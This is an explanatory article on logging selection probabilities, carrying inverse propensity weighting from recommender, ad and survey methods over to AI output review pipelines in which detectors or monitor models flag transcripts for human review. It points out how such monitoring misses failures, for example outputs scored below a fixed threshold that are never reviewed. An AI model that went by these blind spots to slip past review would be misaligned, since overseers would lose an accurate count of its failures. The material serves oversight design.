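# Logging selection probabilities in AI oversight: practices from recommender and ad systems

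## Why recommender and ad systems record the probability of each choice

A recommender system chooses which items, such as articles, films or products, a website shows each visitor. An ad placement system does the same for advertisements. Both keep a log with one row per visit, recording the information the system had about the visitor, what it showed, and what the visitor did next, usually whether they clicked. Engineers use this log to train the next version of the system and to estimate whether a proposed version would have gotten more clicks than the one that was running. Well-kept logs also record the probability with which the system made each choice. Without that probability, engineers can use the log to draw conclusions about the old system but very few about any other.

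### What the log leaves out

Visitors can click only on what is on the page. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) called this the "partial-label" nature of the problem in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. Their log from Yahoo's front page recorded each reader's response to the article on display, but no responses to the articles the system had not chosen. If a new algorithm would have picked a different article, the log has no response to score it by. In ordinary machine learning, by contrast, a photograph labeled "dog" can be used to score any classifier.

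The missing responses are also not a random selection, because logs over-represent the actions the system favours (*Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems*, 2020). Training a model to predict clicks from such a log does not solve this problem. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) gives the example of two ads, one shown a million times and the other a hundred times. A model that has to trade accuracy on one against accuracy on the other will fit the common ad well and the rare one badly, so a system that shows whichever ad has the higher predicted click rate may well pick the rare one.

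Data from a real search engine can mislead in the same way. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) used pages from three hours of traffic on Microsoft's Bing to examine whether the second ad on a page does better when the system expects the top ad to be popular. They drew 2,000 pages where the system's click estimate for the top ad was low and 2,000 where it was high. The second ad drew clicks on 6.2% of the first group and 7.5% of the second, which suggests that a popular top ad helps. But when they also split both groups by the system's estimate for the second ad, the order reversed in each half. Where that estimate was low, the second ad drew clicks on 5.1% of pages with a low estimate for the top ad and 4.8% of pages with a high one. Where it was high, the figures were 18.1% and 15.6%. Their likely explanation is that people who intend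 to buy click more on every ad, and that this intention also raises both of the system's estimates. Another factor that nobody thought of could reverse the result again.

If a system chooses at random which ad each visitor sees, hidden traits of the visitors cannot explain a difference in clicks between the ads, even traits nobody has thought of. The ads do not need equal chances of being shown, as long as the system logs the probability of each choice.

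### The logged tuple and the weighted average

The *logging policy* is the rule, usually partly random, that chose the items in a log. The *target policy* is a different rule whose results someone wants to estimate from that log. The *propensity* is the probability with which the logging policy chose the logged item, given what it knew at the time. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, the paper on Microsoft's Decision Service, write each row of the log as a tuple of four fields, (x, a, r, p):

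- x, the context: what the system knew when it chose
- a, the action: the item it showed
- r, the reward: a click (1) or no click (0)
- p, the propensity of a given x

An invented news site shows what the fourth field is for. The site has two articles, one on sports and one on politics, and two kinds of reader, teenagers and adults, in equal numbers. Its logging policy prefers sports for teenagers and politics for adults. On a random fifth of visits it ignores the preference and picks either article with equal chance. The preferred article therefore appears with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. After 2,000 visits, leaving out the play of chance, the log looks like this:

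| Article | Reader | Visits | Clicks | Propensity | Clicks ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | Teenager | 900 | 180 | 0.9 | 200 |
| Sports | Adult | 100 | 5 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Politics | Adult | 900 | 126 | 0.9 | 140 |
| Politics | Teenager | 100 | 14 | 0.1 | 140 |

Suppose the editor must choose one article to show everybody. The plain average is higher for sports, with 185 clicks from 1,000 showings (18.5%), than for politics, with 140 from 1,000 (14%). But the sports article was shown mostly to teenagers. Dividing each click by its propensity corrects for this and gives 250 clicks for sports over all 2,000 visits (12.5%) and 280 for politics (14%), so politics is the better choice. The 12.5% matches the true rate for an even mix of readers, since teenagers click on sports 20% of the time and adults 5%.

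The general form of this calculation is the *inverse propensity estimator*. For a target policy h and a log of N rows,

estimated reward of h = (1/N) × Σ [1 if h(x) = a, otherwise 0] × r / p

where the sum runs over the rows. Each row counts only if the target policy would have made the same choice, and then it counts 1/p times. If the target policy is itself partly random, its own probability of showing the logged item replaces the yes-or-no test. Yan, in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Recommendation Systems*, has an old recommender that shows an iPhone with probability 0.4 and a new one that shows it with probability 0.6, so each logged click on the iPhone counts 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times.

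Agarwal and Kakade (2019) give a short proof in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* that the estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated logs. For a given visitor, an item appears with probability p. Its reward counts 1/p times if it appears and zero times if it doesn't, so on average it counts p × 1/p = 1 time, as it would in a full record. The proof requires p to be above zero for every item the target policy might show. Agarwal and Kakade also note that where the logging and target policies systematically disagree on some fraction of visits, an error proportional to that fraction is in general unavoidable.

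Small probabilities make estimates less reliable even when they are above zero. In another of Yan's examples, the old system showed an item with probability 0.001 and got a single click, and the new system would show it with probability 0.1. The estimate for the new system counts that click a hundred times, so it depends largely on whether that click happened.

Companies accept the extra field and the deliberate randomness because live experiments are slow. A typical one takes a couple of months, according to Bottou and colleagues, and requires fully implementing the change being tested. Companies can use a log with propensities to answer questions about policies that nobody had thought of when the log was made. The practice is still far from universal. Yan reports that most public recommendation datasets omit the probabilities and names the Open Bandit Dataset as an exception.

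### From survey sampling to search advertising

Survey statisticians used this idea before the web existed, because they often want to sample some units more heavily than others. Penn State's course text *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives the example of estimating the number of job openings in a city. Large firms have most of the openings, so it makes sense to sample them more often, but the plain average over the sampled firms will then be too high. *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities* (2009) credits Hansen and Hurwitz with the first treatment, for designs in which the same unit can be drawn more than once. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) introduced the form that statisticians still use. It estimates a total by adding up y/π over the sampled units, where y is the measurement on a unit and π is the probability that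 the unit is included in the sample.

An example from Penn State shows that dividing by selection probabilities gives the right total on average. Three farms produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in all. A surveyor makes two draws, and on each draw the farms have chances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Their chances of being drawn at least once are therefore 0.51, 0.36 and 0.75. To estimate the total, the surveyor divides each sampled farm's output by its chance of being drawn at least once, then adds the results. A sample of the first two farms gives 11/0.51 + 6/0.36 = 38.24, and a sample of the first and third gives 54.90. Individual estimates can miss the true total, but their average over all possible samples, weighted by each sample's probability, is 42.

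Web companies first used the idea in its simplest form. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, tested news recommenders on more than 33 million recorded events from Yahoo traffic in which articles were chosen at random. When a system picks among K articles with equal chance, every propensity is 1/K and all the weights are the same, so an evaluator can average the results of the visits where the new algorithm picks the same article as the log. But this discards all but about one in K visits, and visitors get randomly chosen articles while the data is collected.

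Bottou and colleagues showed that a large advertising business could use much smaller random changes. On Bing, an ad has to reach a minimum score, called the reserve, to appear above the search results. For one slice of traffic, they multiplied each page's reserve by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. Over five weeks they collected 22 million result pages, along with the multiplier used for each. They reweighted these pages to estimate how many ads and clicks, and how much revenue, Bing would have had per page under higher or lower reserves.

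They also tested the predictions directly, which few such studies can do, by cutting reserves by about 18% on a second slice of traffic over the same weeks. The measurements there closely matched the predictions. The randomness slightly raised the number of prominent ads per page compared with an untouched control slice, but made no significant difference to clicks or revenue. The estimates were much less certain for reserves outside the range that the multipliers had explored.

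### A review pipeline for AI outputs

Companies that run AI models face a related problem when they check the models' outputs. An output may be a chat reply, a piece of code or the record of a whole session in which an AI agent used tools. There are far too many for people to read, so a *detector*, which is either an automated classifier or another AI model acting as a monitor, gives each output a suspicion score. Human reviewers receive the outputs that score above a *flag threshold*, and may receive others through a random audit or a user's report. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported, for example, that people at OpenAI see only the internal coding sessions that the monitor flags as problematic. Reviewers label each output they read, using *failure* for one that broke the standard they were checking. Someone then uses the labels to make a claim about the *population*, meaning all outputs,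 read and unread.

A row in a recommender's log and a row in a review log correspond as follows.

| Recommender or ad system | AI review pipeline |
|---|---|
| A visit, and what the system knows about the visitor | A model output, with its score and other details |
| The item shown | The output reviewed |
| Click or no click | Reviewer's label, failure or no failure |
| Logging policy | The rules that send outputs to reviewers |
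| Propensity | Inclusion probability, π |
| Target policy | Most often, "review everything" |

In the last row of the table, the target policy is to review every output, so the yes-or-no test in the formula is true only for outputs that someone reviewed. The estimate is then the sum of 1/π over the failures found, divided by N, the number of outputs. This is Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 estimator of a total, turned into a rate. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) gives the same estimator for AI evaluation and treats the traffic of a deployed system as a finite population of known size.

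Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs in a week. A detector flags 200, and reviewers read all of them and find 60 failures. Reviewers also read a random 1% of the other 9,800, which is 98 outputs, and find two more failures. Of the 298 outputs they read, 62 failed, or 20.8%. The flagged failures alone are 0.6% of the week's outputs. Neither figure estimates the failure rate across all 10,000 outputs. Weighting each failure by the inverse of its selection probability does, because it counts the 60 flagged failures once each and the other two 100 times each, for a total of 260 failures, or 2.6%. This estimate is imprecise, since a third failure in the random sample would have raised it to 3.6%.

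Reading more outputs does not remove the error caused by uneven selection unless someone corrects for it. Kawano and colleagues note that interactions often reach human graders because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. They tested the effect of uneven selection on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models in which users had graded every response, so the true average was known. They drew samples in which responses the user had rejected came up about twice as often as the others, then averaged the grades as if every response had been equally likely to be drawn. The error persisted as the number of labels grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

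*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest already makes daily estimates of the share of views that go to user-posted content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of entering the daily sample rises with its views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and a small constant keeps that chance above zero for every item. A language model labels the sampled items, and the estimator corrects for the uneven sampling by dividing each item's contribution by the probability of drawing it. Because the risk score never serves as a label and no item has to clear a threshold to enter the sample, the estimates stay comparable when Pinterest changes its enforcement thresholds. Pinterest keeps the actual levels confidential, so outsiders can judge the method only from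 relative figures and a published simulation.

### Where the two settings differ

A recommender picks one item out of many and gets a response to that item on every visit. A review pipeline only decides whether to review each output, and it gets no label for an output that nobody reviews. It therefore needs to record only one probability per output, while a recommender may have to compute a distribution over thousands of candidates.

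The unread outputs still exist, and their number is usually in the log. Dobi and colleagues can often take total views from Pinterest's logs, so they only need to estimate the violating views. Kawano and colleagues point out that when monitoring a deployed AI system, the interactions have already occurred and only the work of reviewing them remains. A team that doubts last month's figure can sample more of last month's outputs if it has kept them, whereas a website can't go back to last month's visitors and show them the other article.

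Labels are less reliable than click records because a reviewer can be wrong, and weighting by 1/π does not correct those errors. The errors distort results most when failures are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one item in a thousand breaks the rules and the labeller wrongly flags one in a thousand of the items that don't, about half of the reported violations are false.

The most important difference between recommender systems and AI oversight is causal. Users can click on an article only if the system shows it, whereas reviewing a transcript afterward doesn't change the transcript. Estimating how many outputs failed is therefore a sampling problem, closer to the wheat farms than to the Bing auction. Blocking, however, changes what happens next. If a detector stops an agent halfway through a task, the rest of the session never takes place, and no reviewer can label it. A user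 who meets a refusal may rephrase the request, which changes the outputs that follow. Bottou and colleagues had the same difficulty with ads, because each page slightly affects how willing users are to come back and how much advertisers bid. Their estimates assume that these reactions don't occur, and they advise measuring proxies for user and advertiser satisfaction to see how well the assumption holds. A pipeline that only reviews outputs doesn't need that assumption to count last week's failures, but one that blocks outputs needs either the assumption or a live experiment to estimate what a different threshold would have done.

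## Inclusion probability: the number to record

Review logs often hold numbers that look much like inclusion probabilities, but dividing by them usually gives a wrong total.

### The definition

A selection procedure gives each sample it could produce a probability. Kim (2024), in *Statistics in Survey Sampling*, defines a unit's *inclusion probability*, π, as the sum of the probabilities of the samples that contain it. In one of Kim's examples with three units, the procedure picks the first and second with probability 0.5, the first and third with 0.25, and the second and third with 0.25. The first unit's π is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, the second's is also 0.75, and the third's is 0.5.

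These three numbers add up to 2 because inclusion probabilities add up to the number of items selected (*Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation*, 2022). A recommender's propensities for one visit add up to 1, since the system shows one item.

π is the probability that a review pipeline selects a given model output, by any route, under the rules in force at the time. It describes the procedure before the random draw, so an output that nobody read also has a π.

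Dividing by the inclusion probability π makes each failure count once on average. If an analyst divides by some other number p, each failure counts π/p times on average, and the total is right only if the errors happen to cancel.

### A million transcripts

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 agent transcripts from one month, and its detector flagged 10,000 of them. Reviewers read a random 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and find 400 failures. They also read a random 4,950 of the 990,000 unflagged transcripts and find 10 failures.

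| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Transcripts read | 2,000 | 4,950 | 6,950 |
| Inclusion probability, π | 0.2 | 0.005 | |
| Failures found | 400 | 10 | 410 |
| Weight, 1/π | 5 | 200 | |
| Estimated failures | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Standard error | 80 | 630 | 635 |

The weighted total is 400 × 5 + 10 × 200 = 4,000 failures, or 0.4% of all transcripts. The detector's recall, the share of all failures it catches, is about 50%. The unweighted failure rate is 410/6,950, or 5.9%, almost 15 times the weighted rate.

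Another random draw would have given a somewhat different total, and the standard error measures how much such totals typically vary. For a random sample of n outputs from a group of N, Kim gives the variance of the estimated total as

(N² / n) × (1 − n/N) × s²

where s² is the variance of the labels. For yes-or-no labels, s² is very nearly the failure rate times one minus the failure rate. The flagged group contributes 10,000²/2,000 × 0.8 × 0.16 = 6,400. The unflagged group contributes 990,000²/4,950 × 0.995 × 0.002016, or about 397,000. Since reviewers drew the two samples separately, the variances add, and the square root of the sum is 635, or about 640 failures in round numbers.

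The unflagged group, where reviewers found only ten failures, accounts for 98% of that variance. Reading the other 8,000 flagged transcripts would lower the standard error only from 635 to 630, while reading 8,000 more unflagged ones would lower it to about 400 if reviewers kept finding failures at the same rate.

A standard error that depends on ten cases is itself unreliable. In *On combining independent probability samples*, Grafström, Ekström and colleagues (2019) simulated a population of 1,000 units in which only 100 had a value above zero. They drew a million samples of 200, and the correlation between the estimated total and its estimated variance was 0.974. The same thing happens with the transcripts. If reviewers had found five unflagged failures instead of ten, the estimate would have been 3,000 with a standard error of about 450. If they had found fifteen, it would have been 5,000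 with a standard error of about 780. A team that happens to find few failures therefore gets an estimate that is too low and looks more precise than it is. Recall is also uncertain, since an exact 95% interval for a count of ten runs from 4.8 to 18.4, which puts recall between 35% and 68%.

### Numbers that look like inclusion probabilities

A detector's score for an output can't replace π, which describes the review procedure. In the example, a transcript that scored just above the flag threshold and one with the highest possible score both have a π of 0.2. Suppose the flagged failures typically scored 0.95 and the unflagged ones 0.1. Dividing by the scores rather than by π would give 400/0.95 + 10/0.1, or about 520 failures instead of 4,000.

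Scores can still help decide which π an output gets. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups a model's outputs by the model's reported confidence and samples at random within each group. The accuracy estimate doesn't require the confidence to be calibrated, and even badly calibrated confidence is useful if it separates outputs with different accuracy. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) sorts administrative texts into six groups by how three language models classified them. Within a group, a text's π rises with the amount of money assigned to it, up to a maximum of 1, and the texts of the 71 largest research grants and commitments all enter the sample. Another 391 texts have a π of zero. The models' votes and the amount of money both help set the inclusion probability, but neither is the probability itself.

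The estimated chance of failure is easy to confuse with π because the two often rise and fall together. Kim shows that the weighted total varies least when π is proportional to the quantity the survey measures, so a well-planned audit gives likely failures a higher π. In the flagged group, the failure rate and π are both 20%. In the unflagged group, the failure rate is 0.2% and π is 0.5%. The estimated chance of failure is a forecast and may be wrong. But if a team decides to read an output with probability 0.2 and carries out the draw correctly, the output's π is exactly 0.2, however poor the forecast was.

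A nominal sampling rate is a setting, such as "audit 0.5%". It equals π only if the audit is the only way the output could have reached reviewers and they read everything the audit picks. The overall review rate is not a substitute for π either, since reviewers in the example read 0.695% of the transcripts but no individual transcript had that chance of review.

### Design probability and realized fraction

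The fraction of outputs that reviewers happened to read is the closest of these numbers to π. For example, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested software that uses language models to remove signs of race from police reports before California prosecutors make an initial charging decision. A stronger language model checked 4,879 documents for anything the software had missed. Because this model might miss the same things as the software, a person labeled a random sample of the documents, and the researchers used these labels to correct the checking model's errors.

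They aimed for 80 short documents (under 250 words) and 20 long ones. The computer randomly chose whether to include each document, independently of the others, so the final numbers could differ from the targets.

| | Short documents | Long documents |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 2,081 | 2,798 |
| Target | 80 | 20 |
| Design probability | 0.0384 | 0.00715 |
| Documents drawn | 78 | 25 |
| Realized fraction | 0.0375 | 0.0089 |

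Walia and colleagues used the design probabilities in their estimates. By chance, the fraction of long documents actually sampled was 25% higher than the design probability (π) of 0.00715. At that π, each sampled long document represents about 140, so the 25 in the sample represent about 3,500, although only 2,798 exist. Such errors average out over many draws but can be large in a single draw.

In a starker example from Kim, each of 600 students has a 1/6 chance of entering a sample, and 90 do instead of the expected 100. Even if all 90 passed their test, the weighted number of passes is 90 × 6 = 540, and dividing it by 600 gives a pass rate of 90%. Dividing by the sum of the weights, which is also 540, gives 100%. When all members of a group have the same π, this correction amounts to using the realized fraction, and Kim finds it generally more precise.

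The log should hold the design probability, even though an analyst may have good reason to use the realized fraction. Anyone can compute the realized fraction later by counting rows, but nobody can recover the targets of 80 and 20 from the counts 78 and 25. An analyst also can't use the realized fraction to tell bad luck from selection. If the reviewer had skipped the hardest long documents, the fraction would have looked just as ordinary. In small groups, the realized fraction may be useless. At a rate of 0.5%, a group of 40 outputs has an 82% chance that nobody reads any of them, which makes the realized fraction zero.

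### Combining selection routes

In the million-transcript example, reviewers drew the 0.5% audit only from unflagged transcripts, so each transcript had one route to a reviewer. Suppose instead that the audit covers all transcripts. A flagged transcript then has a 0.2 chance of review because of the flag and a 0.005 chance through the audit. For two independent routes, Grafström and colleagues give

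π = π₁ + π₂ − π₁π₂ = 0.2 + 0.005 − 0.001 = 0.204

The subtraction avoids counting a transcript twice when both routes pick it. If there is a third route, the analyst applies the formula again to 0.204 and the third route's probability.

Recording only the probability for the route that picked a transcript can cause a large error. The audit would reach about 50 flagged transcripts, including about ten failures. If the log gives these a π of 0.005, each failure counts 200 times, and the ten add 2,000 to the total. But the sample drawn from the flags already accounts for all 2,000 flagged failures, so the estimate for that group doubles. To avoid this, the log needs each transcript's probability under every route, including those that didn't pick it. It also needs an identifier that shows when two routes picked the same transcript.

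Combining routes can make an estimate much more precise. In one simulation by Grafström and colleagues, the variance was about 517,000 for a simple random sample of 50 units, about 498,000 for a sample of 50 divided between two groups, and 249,000 for the two samples combined. But they warn that combining very different designs can give a worse result than using the better sample alone.

The formula fails if the result of one draw changes the probabilities in the other. *Rare-Feature-Adaptive Subsampling for Big Data Regression* (2026) uses a first sample to set the probabilities for a second. The combined value then only approximates π, because a different first sample would have set different probabilities for the second. The same would happen in a review pipeline if a team used Monday's audit results to decide which transcripts from the same backlog to read on Tuesday.

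### Full queues and fixed sample sizes

Suppose the pipeline sends a random 30% of flagged transcripts, or 3,000, to a queue, but reviewers have time for only 2,000. If they choose the 2,000 at random, π is 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. If they read in order of arrival, π stays at 0.3 for early transcripts and falls to zero for those that arrive too late. If they read the highest scores first, π falls to zero for low-scoring transcripts instead. Reviewers read 20% of flagged transcripts in all three cases, so the review count alone doesn't show how they chose which ones to read.

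*Reservoir sampling* deals with overflow by keeping a list of fixed length. The first 2,000 flagged transcripts fill the list. After that, the k-th transcript enters with probability 2,000/k and replaces a randomly chosen one. Kim proves that whenever the process stops, every transcript that has arrived has the same chance of being on the list. The 4,000th transcript, for instance, enters with probability 0.5, but once 10,000 have arrived, its chance of being on the list is 0.2. The system has to record π when the list closes, because the probability at entry is too high.

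If reviewers draw exactly 2,000 of 10,000 transcripts without replacement, and each transcript is equally likely to be drawn, π is n/N = 0.2. Log this number, rather than the 1/10,000 chance of picking a particular transcript on the first draw. In this design the realized fraction always equals π, unless reviewers fail to read some of the transcripts they drew. If some transcripts have a higher chance than others on each draw, multiplying a transcript's chance on one draw by the number of draws only approximates π. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses such an approximation at Pinterest, where each item's chance of selection is small.

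### Outputs from the same conversation

Reviewers often select conversations but count failures by output. If they pick 0.5% of conversations at random and read every output in them, each output has an inclusion probability (π) of 0.005. If they instead read two randomly chosen outputs from a conversation with ten, π for each of the ten is 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001.

If the system picks 0.5% of outputs and the reviewer labels the whole conversation for context, an output gets a label whenever the system picks any output from its conversation. For a conversation with 20 outputs, that probability is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 0.095, which is 19 times the configured rate. An analyst who divides the number of labeled failures by 0.005 will overcount the failures in such conversations by the same factor.

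Outputs from one conversation also tend to succeed or fail together, so an analyst learns less from 100 of them than from 100 outputs from separate conversations. According to Kim, sampling whole conversations multiplies the variance by about 1 + (M − 1)ρ, where M is the number of outputs per conversation and ρ is the correlation between outputs in the same conversation. With 11 outputs per conversation and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance doubles.

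### User reports

Nobody sets the probability that a user reports an output. It depends on whether the user notices the failure and cares enough to report it, so it probably differs between failures and other outputs, and among kinds of failure. *Semiparametric Efficient Data Integration Using the Dual-Frame Sampling Framework* (2026) discusses the same difficulty in surveys that combine a random sample with one whose selection mechanism is unknown. It cites a 2021 proposal by Kim and Tam to treat the second sample as an incomplete list of the population and combine it with a random sample from a complete list.

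A review team can do something similar by treating a report as a trait of the output, like a flag. Suppose users report 500 of the unflagged transcripts, and reviewers read them all and find 100 failures. Given a report, the probability of review is 1, so each of these failures counts once. Reviewers then draw the random audit from the 989,500 transcripts that have neither a flag nor a report. The team doesn't need to know why users reported some failures and missed others, because each reported transcript represents only itself. The team does need a cutoff date for reports, since some will arrive after the audit. If the team instead logged the audit's π of 0.005 for the reported transcripts, their 100 failures would count as 20,000.

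*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) handled an earlier audit in this way. It had already checked 200 passages from company filings, chosen to over-represent likely positives and likely misses. It kept those 200 as a separate, fully checked group and drew 800 more at random from the remaining 26,079, recording the inclusion probability for each of 150 combinations of model prediction, period, filing type and sector. It also used the labels for all 1,000 passages to refine the model's prompt and settings, so they are not an independent test of the final model.

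### When the standard error needs joint probabilities

Estimating the total requires only each output's own π. The standard error may also require the *joint inclusion probability* π_ij, which is the probability that outputs i and j both enter the sample. Kim's general estimator of the variance is a sum over all pairs of sampled outputs,

Σᵢ Σⱼ [(π_ij − πᵢπⱼ) / π_ij] × (yᵢ/πᵢ) × (yⱼ/πⱼ)

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and π_ii is simply πᵢ. If the system decides about each output independently, π_ij equals πᵢπⱼ for any two different outputs, and those pairs drop out. Each failure then adds (1 − π)/π² to the variance. In the million-transcript example that would be 20 for a flagged failure and 39,800 for an unflagged one. The standard error would be 637, almost the same as the 635 for samples of fixed size. In simple random samples of fixed size, joint probabilities follow from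 the numbers of outputs in the group and in the sample, so the log doesn't need to hold them separately.

Analysts need joint probabilities when the system selects outputs together, as with whole conversations, or when it draws a fixed number with unequal probabilities. They also need them to calculate the standard error for combined routes. If reviewers read every 200th transcript from a random starting point, each transcript has a π of 0.005, but most pairs can never appear in the same sample, so their joint probability is zero. Kim notes that this design has no unbiased estimator of the variance.

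A million outputs form about 500 billion pairs, so storing every joint probability is impractical. Joint probabilities are also hard to calculate, particularly for large populations, according to *Exact and approximation formulas for second-order inclusion probabilities in randomized systematic sampling* (van Berkel and Vondenhoff, 2026). *A simple variance estimator for unequal probability sampling without replacement* reports that analysts rarely use one of the standard textbook variance formulas because of this difficulty, and that the simpler substitutes often overstate the variance when the sample is a large share of the population. Approximations can still work well. *Evaluation of Variance Approximations and Estimators in Maximum Entropy Sampling* (Matei and Tillé) compared 20 variance estimators in simulations of fixed-size designs that are as random as their unequal probabilities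 allow, and found that an accurate estimate doesn't require joint probabilities. If the log records the sampling method, the group and the conversation identifier alongside π, an analyst can calculate or approximate the joint probabilities when needed.

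## Random selection and the outputs that are never reviewed

An inclusion probability is meaningful only if the pipeline selects outputs for review at random, and many pipelines don't. If reviewers read every output above the flag threshold and no others, the inclusion probability π is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. A team can log both values correctly and still learn nothing about the outputs below the threshold, because weighting only scales up the failures that reviewers found, and they read no outputs in that range.

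A configured audit rate doesn't establish selection probabilities unless transcripts are chosen by a random draw. If a reviewer meets a 5% target by opening whichever transcripts look interesting, nobody knows the probability that any given transcript would be selected.

### Support

*Support* is the condition that every output in the population has a π above zero. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that when a recommender's log lacks support, the inverse propensity estimator leaves out exactly the reward that the target policy would earn from items the logging policy had no chance of showing. In a review pipeline, the estimate leaves out the failures among outputs with a π of zero, however long the team collects data. Without its random audit, the million-transcript log would have been consistent with any total from about 2,000 to 992,000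 failures.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three items that can appear in six orders. The old system always shows the same order, and the new one would show it 10% of the time, so that order's weight is 0.1/1 = 0.1. The other five orders have no weight because the old system never shows them, and calculating one would mean dividing by zero. The estimator in effect scores them as zero, so the new system gets credit only for the 10% of visits on which it would show the same order as the old one.

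Scoring unobserved outcomes as zero can also make the worse of two policies look better. Sachdeva and colleagues consider rewards between −1 and 0, with a good policy that averages −0.1 and a bad one that averages −0.7. If the bad policy chooses actions that the logging policy never takes at least 60% of the time, a learning algorithm may prefer it even with unlimited data, because zero is the best possible score. Failure counts have the same problem. If a new model's failures get lower detector scores than the old model's did, more of them fall below the review threshold and are not counted, so the estimated failure rate drops.

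Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to live with missing support. A review team could use any of them:

- Narrow the claim to outputs that had a chance of review, for example "20% of flagged transcripts failed".
- Predict the missing labels with a model, which then has to judge outputs unlike those it learned from.
- Evaluate only new rules that stay mostly within the support, such as a higher flag threshold.

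They found the last option particularly effective for learning recommendation policies. It can't produce a failure rate for all outputs, though, because in a pipeline that reviews only flagged outputs, most outputs are unflagged and have no chance of being reviewed.

Tanaka and colleagues get around a fixed ranking by using the randomness in users' clicks. Users sometimes click on an item in third place, though less often than on one in first. They weight what follows a click, such as a purchase, by the click probability under the new system divided by that under the old. In their example, the item in third place has a click probability of 0.2 under the old system and 0.48 under the new one, so each purchase of it counts 2.4 times. But the old system must have put the item somewhere on the page, and an output below a fixed threshold is more like an item that never appeared.

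### How Stripe lets some suspected fraud through

Stripe processes payments for online businesses. Its fraud model scores each payment, and Stripe blocks the ones with high scores. A blocked payment is never charged, so the cardholder has nothing to dispute and Stripe can't find out whether it was fraudulent.

In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes a team that trains a fraud model on one year's payments and starts blocking every payment that scores above 50. A year later the team trains a second model the same way, and it does much worse in validation. The first model has changed the data. Fraudsters also change their behavior, but Manapat doesn't think that accounts for such a large drop. In the abstract of an earlier talk with the same title, Manapat explains that if the current model blocks some kinds of fraud more than others, its successor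 will learn mostly to detect the fraud that is left. The team also can't tell how well the first model is working in production, or what would happen if it raised the threshold to 70.

Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments that it would otherwise have blocked. Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented figures for a million payments:

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
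|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Probability of being let through | 1 | 0.05 |
| Payments let through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraudulent payments among them | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated fraudulent payments | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Of the 5,000 released payments, 4,000 were fraudulent, so the model's precision is about 80%. Its estimated recall is 80,000/90,000, or 0.89. Without the released payments, the team would know about the 10,000 frauds it missed but not how many it had stopped. That number could be anywhere from zero to 100,000, which would put recall between zero and 0.91.

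Letting through a flat 5% is wasteful, because a payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, and allowing it costs money and reveals little. Payments scoring just above 50 are more uncertain, so Stripe replaced the flat rate with a curve that lets through many payments at a score of 51, fewer at 60, fewer still at 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at 100. Manapat suggests that a company willing to lose $10,000 a month to fraud for the sake of evaluation should treat that amount as a budget and spend most of it near the threshold.

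For each payment, Stripe logs an identifier, the score, the probability of letting the payment through, the decision under the original rule, and the decision it actually took. Manapat's example has five payments, shown here with their outcomes and weights:

| Score | Probability of being let through | Original decision | Actual decision | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Allow | Allow | Legitimate | 1 |
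| 45 | 1 | Allow | Allow | Fraud | 1 |
| 55 | 0.3 | Block | Block | Unknown | |
| 65 | 0.2 | Block | Allow | Fraud | 5 |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | Block | Allow | Legitimate | 4 |

These rows are enough to evaluate thresholds that Stripe never used. At the current threshold of 50, payments with a total weight of 9 score above the threshold, and fraud accounts for 5 of that weight, so precision is 5/9, or 0.56. All the fraud together has a weight of 6, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83. A threshold of 62 would raise precision to 1 and leave recall at 0.83. A threshold of 40 would catch all the fraud with a precision of 0.6.

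Manapat reports two difficulties at Stripe. A fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times in a row. Because these attempts aren't independent, Stripe has to release or block the whole payment session. The second difficulty is that a payment released with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so Stripe's estimates over a rolling 90-day window changed sharply whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

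### When the random step is an extra review

Stripe has no labels above its threshold, where fraud is common. A pipeline that reads only flagged outputs has no labels for the rest, where failures are usually rare. A random sample of those unflagged outputs therefore has far fewer failures than a Stripe sample of the same size has fraudulent charges.

Letting a fraudulent payment through costs somebody money, whereas an extra review takes a reviewer's time and leaves the output unchanged. A review team therefore has no reason to avoid the highest scores. Its curve can run the opposite way from Stripe's, with π at or near 1 for the most suspicious outputs and lower for the rest. π must stay above zero even for the least suspicious outputs.

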